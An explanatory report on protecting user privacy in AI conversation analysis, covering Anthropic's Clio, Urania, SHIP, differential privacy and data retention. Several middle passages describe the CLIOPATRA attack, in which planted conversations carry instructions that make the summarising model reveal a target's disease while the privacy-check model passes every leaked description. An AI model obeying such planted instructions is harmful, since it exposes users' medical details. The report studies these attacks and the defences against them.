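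In a privacy test, a model graded 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. If a company shared the summaries' vectors instead of the cluster descriptions, about 75 of the 5,000 vectors would therefore come from text containing such information.

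These grades measure whether someone is identifiable, so a summary can mention an illness and still pass. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a copy of Clio and gave it 100 artificial medical conversations. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote the summaries, 49% revealed the disease, 53% the person's gender and 22% their age.

#### Using Clio to catch misuse

Clio's privacy results don't apply to the runs used to find misuse. In these runs, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to accounts, because staff need to find the people responsible. Users' privacy then depends on who can access the results. Tamkin and colleagues say only a small number of authorised staff can, and that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone.

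These runs revealed groups of accounts whose conversations looked harmless or unremarkable individually. In one case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In another, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

#### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and given outside researchers limited access to it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them on its own servers and returned only categories and percentages. When the categories revealed misuse, Anthropic passed the aggregated results to its safety staff.

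Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that staff read every cluster description before releasing it, and removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Anthropic then gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify somebody from the results. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

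Annamalai and colleagues tested a threat that the audit left out, in which an attacker plants their own conversations. These resemble the target's conversation so that they will be placed in the same cluster. They also contain instructions meant to make the summarising model reveal what the target said. The attacker already knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the target has.

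In the paper's headline result, the attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations with almost perfect precision. That figure comes from a copy of Clio built with Qwen models, and Anthropic never designed Clio's prompts for those models. With Claude models, the attack gave an answer for 17 of the 100 targets, and all 17 answers were right. In a separate test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded for 26% of targets when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations and for 2% when it analysed 100,000.

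Clio's final privacy check would not have stopped these leaks. Across four families of models, the attack extracted a disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and the checking model accepted every one. It gave the top grade to more than half of them, often because they contained no names. In Tamkin and colleagues' test, the checking model was right 98% of the time, but its task was to find details such as names, addresses and financial information.

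Anthropic considers the attack impractical because an outsider doesn't know when a study will sample conversations or what it will ask, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and get past human review. This argument is reasonable for an occasional research study, but it would be weaker for a monitoring system that runs every day and regularly sends cluster descriptions to a partner, since an attacker could plant conversations at any time and try repeatedly.

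### Sending a label or a score

A company can also run the classifier on its own servers and send only the result. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.3 bits, compared with 24,576 bits for a vector of 768 numbers. No inverter can reconstruct a sentence from either result. The result can still be sensitive, for example if it is a "self-harm" label attached to a user code.

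Many labels together can also single out a conversation. Annamalai and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI that sorts ChatGPT conversations with five classifiers, each with up to 333 labels. If all five had that many, there would be about four trillion possible combinations (333⁵). OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, but a company that sent every label assigned to each prompt would be sending a nearly unique identifier for it.

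A partner who receives only labels can raise an alarm or block an account, but can't tell whether the classifier was right. Tamkin and colleagues needed the conversations themselves to find errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for clusters where the scores disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

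### Sharing counts

A count such as "4,210 users asked for help with phishing this week" reveals little about any one of them, but subtraction can sometimes expose a single conversation or user. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system hides the third category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration. Similarly, a receiver who compares the totals from before and after one user joins can work out what that user added.

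Differential privacy can limit such leaks from a single large count with almost no loss of accuracy. If each user adds at most one to the count, random noise with a typical size of about 1 gives a privacy budget of ε = 1. This noise makes no practical difference to a count of 4,210.

#### Urania

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to a simplified version of Clio. It embeds a summary of each conversation and groups the embeddings using a private form of k-means, which adds noise when calculating the cluster centres. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. A language model then chooses up to five keywords, from a fixed list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample from each remaining cluster. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a description of the cluster from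 the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

The guarantee doesn't depend on a model following instructions. If the first model picked keywords badly, even because of a planted conversation, each conversation could still change only a few counts by one, and the noise would limit what anyone could learn from those changes. Clio lacks this protection if its models fail to remove private details.

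The cost is a large loss of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how well Urania's topics overlapped with those of the version without privacy, using a public collection of a million conversations:

| Setting | Total ε | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

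The totals add the privacy budgets for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the choice of the keyword list. At ε = 17, an output can be up to 24 million times as likely with a conversation in the data as without it, so the setting that kept most topics guarantees very little privacy. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the lowest privacy setting to 300 at the highest, mainly because the private clustering produced fewer usable centres.

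The keyword noise probably hurts small clusters too. Each conversation can affect five counts, so at the high-privacy setting the noise on each count is typically about 5. With 200 keywords, at least one unused keyword would probably get a count of 20 or more, and it could appear in the description of a small cluster.

Language models comparing the two versions chose Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, but both versions averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately.

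The guarantee also applies per conversation rather than per user, so the limit on ε is ten times as high for someone with ten conversations in the data.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with a keyword list of diseases. At ε = 25 with Claude models, the attacker was right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the attacker was right 65% of the time with Claude and 100% with Qwen. Kairouz is also an author of *Urania*, but the result is what one would expect from the mathematics.

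Google has since used Urania on real prompts, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of how people generate and edit images.

#### Asking the questions in advance

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gets more detail by having analysts write their questions first. A language model identifies which facts the questions need, such as the topic and the kind of request, and sorts each conversation into categories. The system then adds noise to the category counts and generates a table of made-up records with roughly the same statistics. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget.

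At ε = 1, SHIP's table gave correct answers to 63% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 6% for Urania's descriptions. The size of this gap may be misleading, because Chen and colleagues designed the test around the kind of question SHIP handles, and its reference answers use three levels of categories, as SHIP does. SHIP's score fell to 59% at ε = 10, although less noise should help, which suggests that other sources of error matter more than the noise added for privacy.

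This approach suits monitoring questions such as "Which kinds of fraud are rising, and in which languages?" It is less useful for noticing something that nobody thought to ask about. It also did badly with long sequences of topics, because most complete sequences are too rare to be distinguished from the noise. It could miss a harmful project spread over many innocent-looking steps for the same reason.

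### The misuse that a count hides

The main objection to sharing only aggregates is that the worst misuse may involve only one person. A single user asking for help with a biological weapon matters more than 4,000 asking for help with spam. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns across many conversations.

With differential privacy, this limitation follows from the guarantee. Suppose an alarm based on the protected statistics goes off 1% of the time when the dangerous conversation is absent. At ε = 1, it can go off at most about 2.7% of the time when the conversation is present. Any system that reliably detected the conversation would break the guarantee.

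The usual reply is that the company can catch this user without sharing anything. A detector on its own servers can scan the full text and flag the conversation for authorised staff to open. Anthropic already works roughly this way. A few designated staff review flagged conversations in a secure environment, using clusters to help decide where to look, and the company shares aggregate data with outsiders.

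This is a good answer for misuse within one company, but it has drawbacks. With the NVIDIA error rates used earlier, 100,000 prompts would produce about 3,200 alarms, nearly all of them false. If each took two minutes to check, staff would spend more than 100 hours reading messages, mostly from innocent people. Showing reviewers a redacted summary first, and the full text only if the summary looks serious, would reduce both the time and the intrusion.

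Local review also can't detect a plan split between several companies' models, which Tamkin and colleagues list among the things Clio may miss. Companies could detect some of these plans without exchanging users' vectors. Once staff have confirmed an attack, they can rewrite its prompt without the user's details and send the new text to partners, who search their own logs and review any matches. This wouldn't help if each company's share of the plan looked harmless.

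### Who can open the text, and when to delete it

Access rules should make it possible to trace who read a prompt and why. The system can require a reviewer to give a reason before opening a conversation, record the reviewer's name and the time, and show only the flagged part at first. Somebody outside the review team should check a sample of these records.

That person then knows a great deal, a problem Bluemke and colleagues call recursive oversight. They suggest cryptographic tools that would let an auditor confirm that a check ran correctly without seeing the data. For example, an auditor could confirm that every opened conversation had a matching alarm without reading the conversations.

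Providers can keep flagged prompts for a long time. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed providers' policies as of September 2025. Anthropic normally deleted conversations after 30 days if users had opted out of training, and after five years if they had not. It kept flagged prompts for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. A score can therefore remain on file for five years after the text is deleted, when nobody can check whether the flag was a mistake. Courts can also override a deletion schedule. At the time, a US court order required OpenAI to keep consumers' chats, including deleted ones.

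A vector should have the same deletion date as its text. If a company deletes a prompt after 30 days but keeps the vector, anyone with the encoder may still be able to recover the prompt or test guesses about it. The same date should apply to the summary, the summary's vector and any copies that partners hold. Deletion also has to cover the index files and backups discussed earlier.

Matching needs a lasting record of known attacks. For each confirmed attack, the company can keep and embed the rewritten version, and delete the user's original prompt and its vector on schedule. It can also keep old counts that cover thousands of users, since removing one person's prompt would hardly change them.
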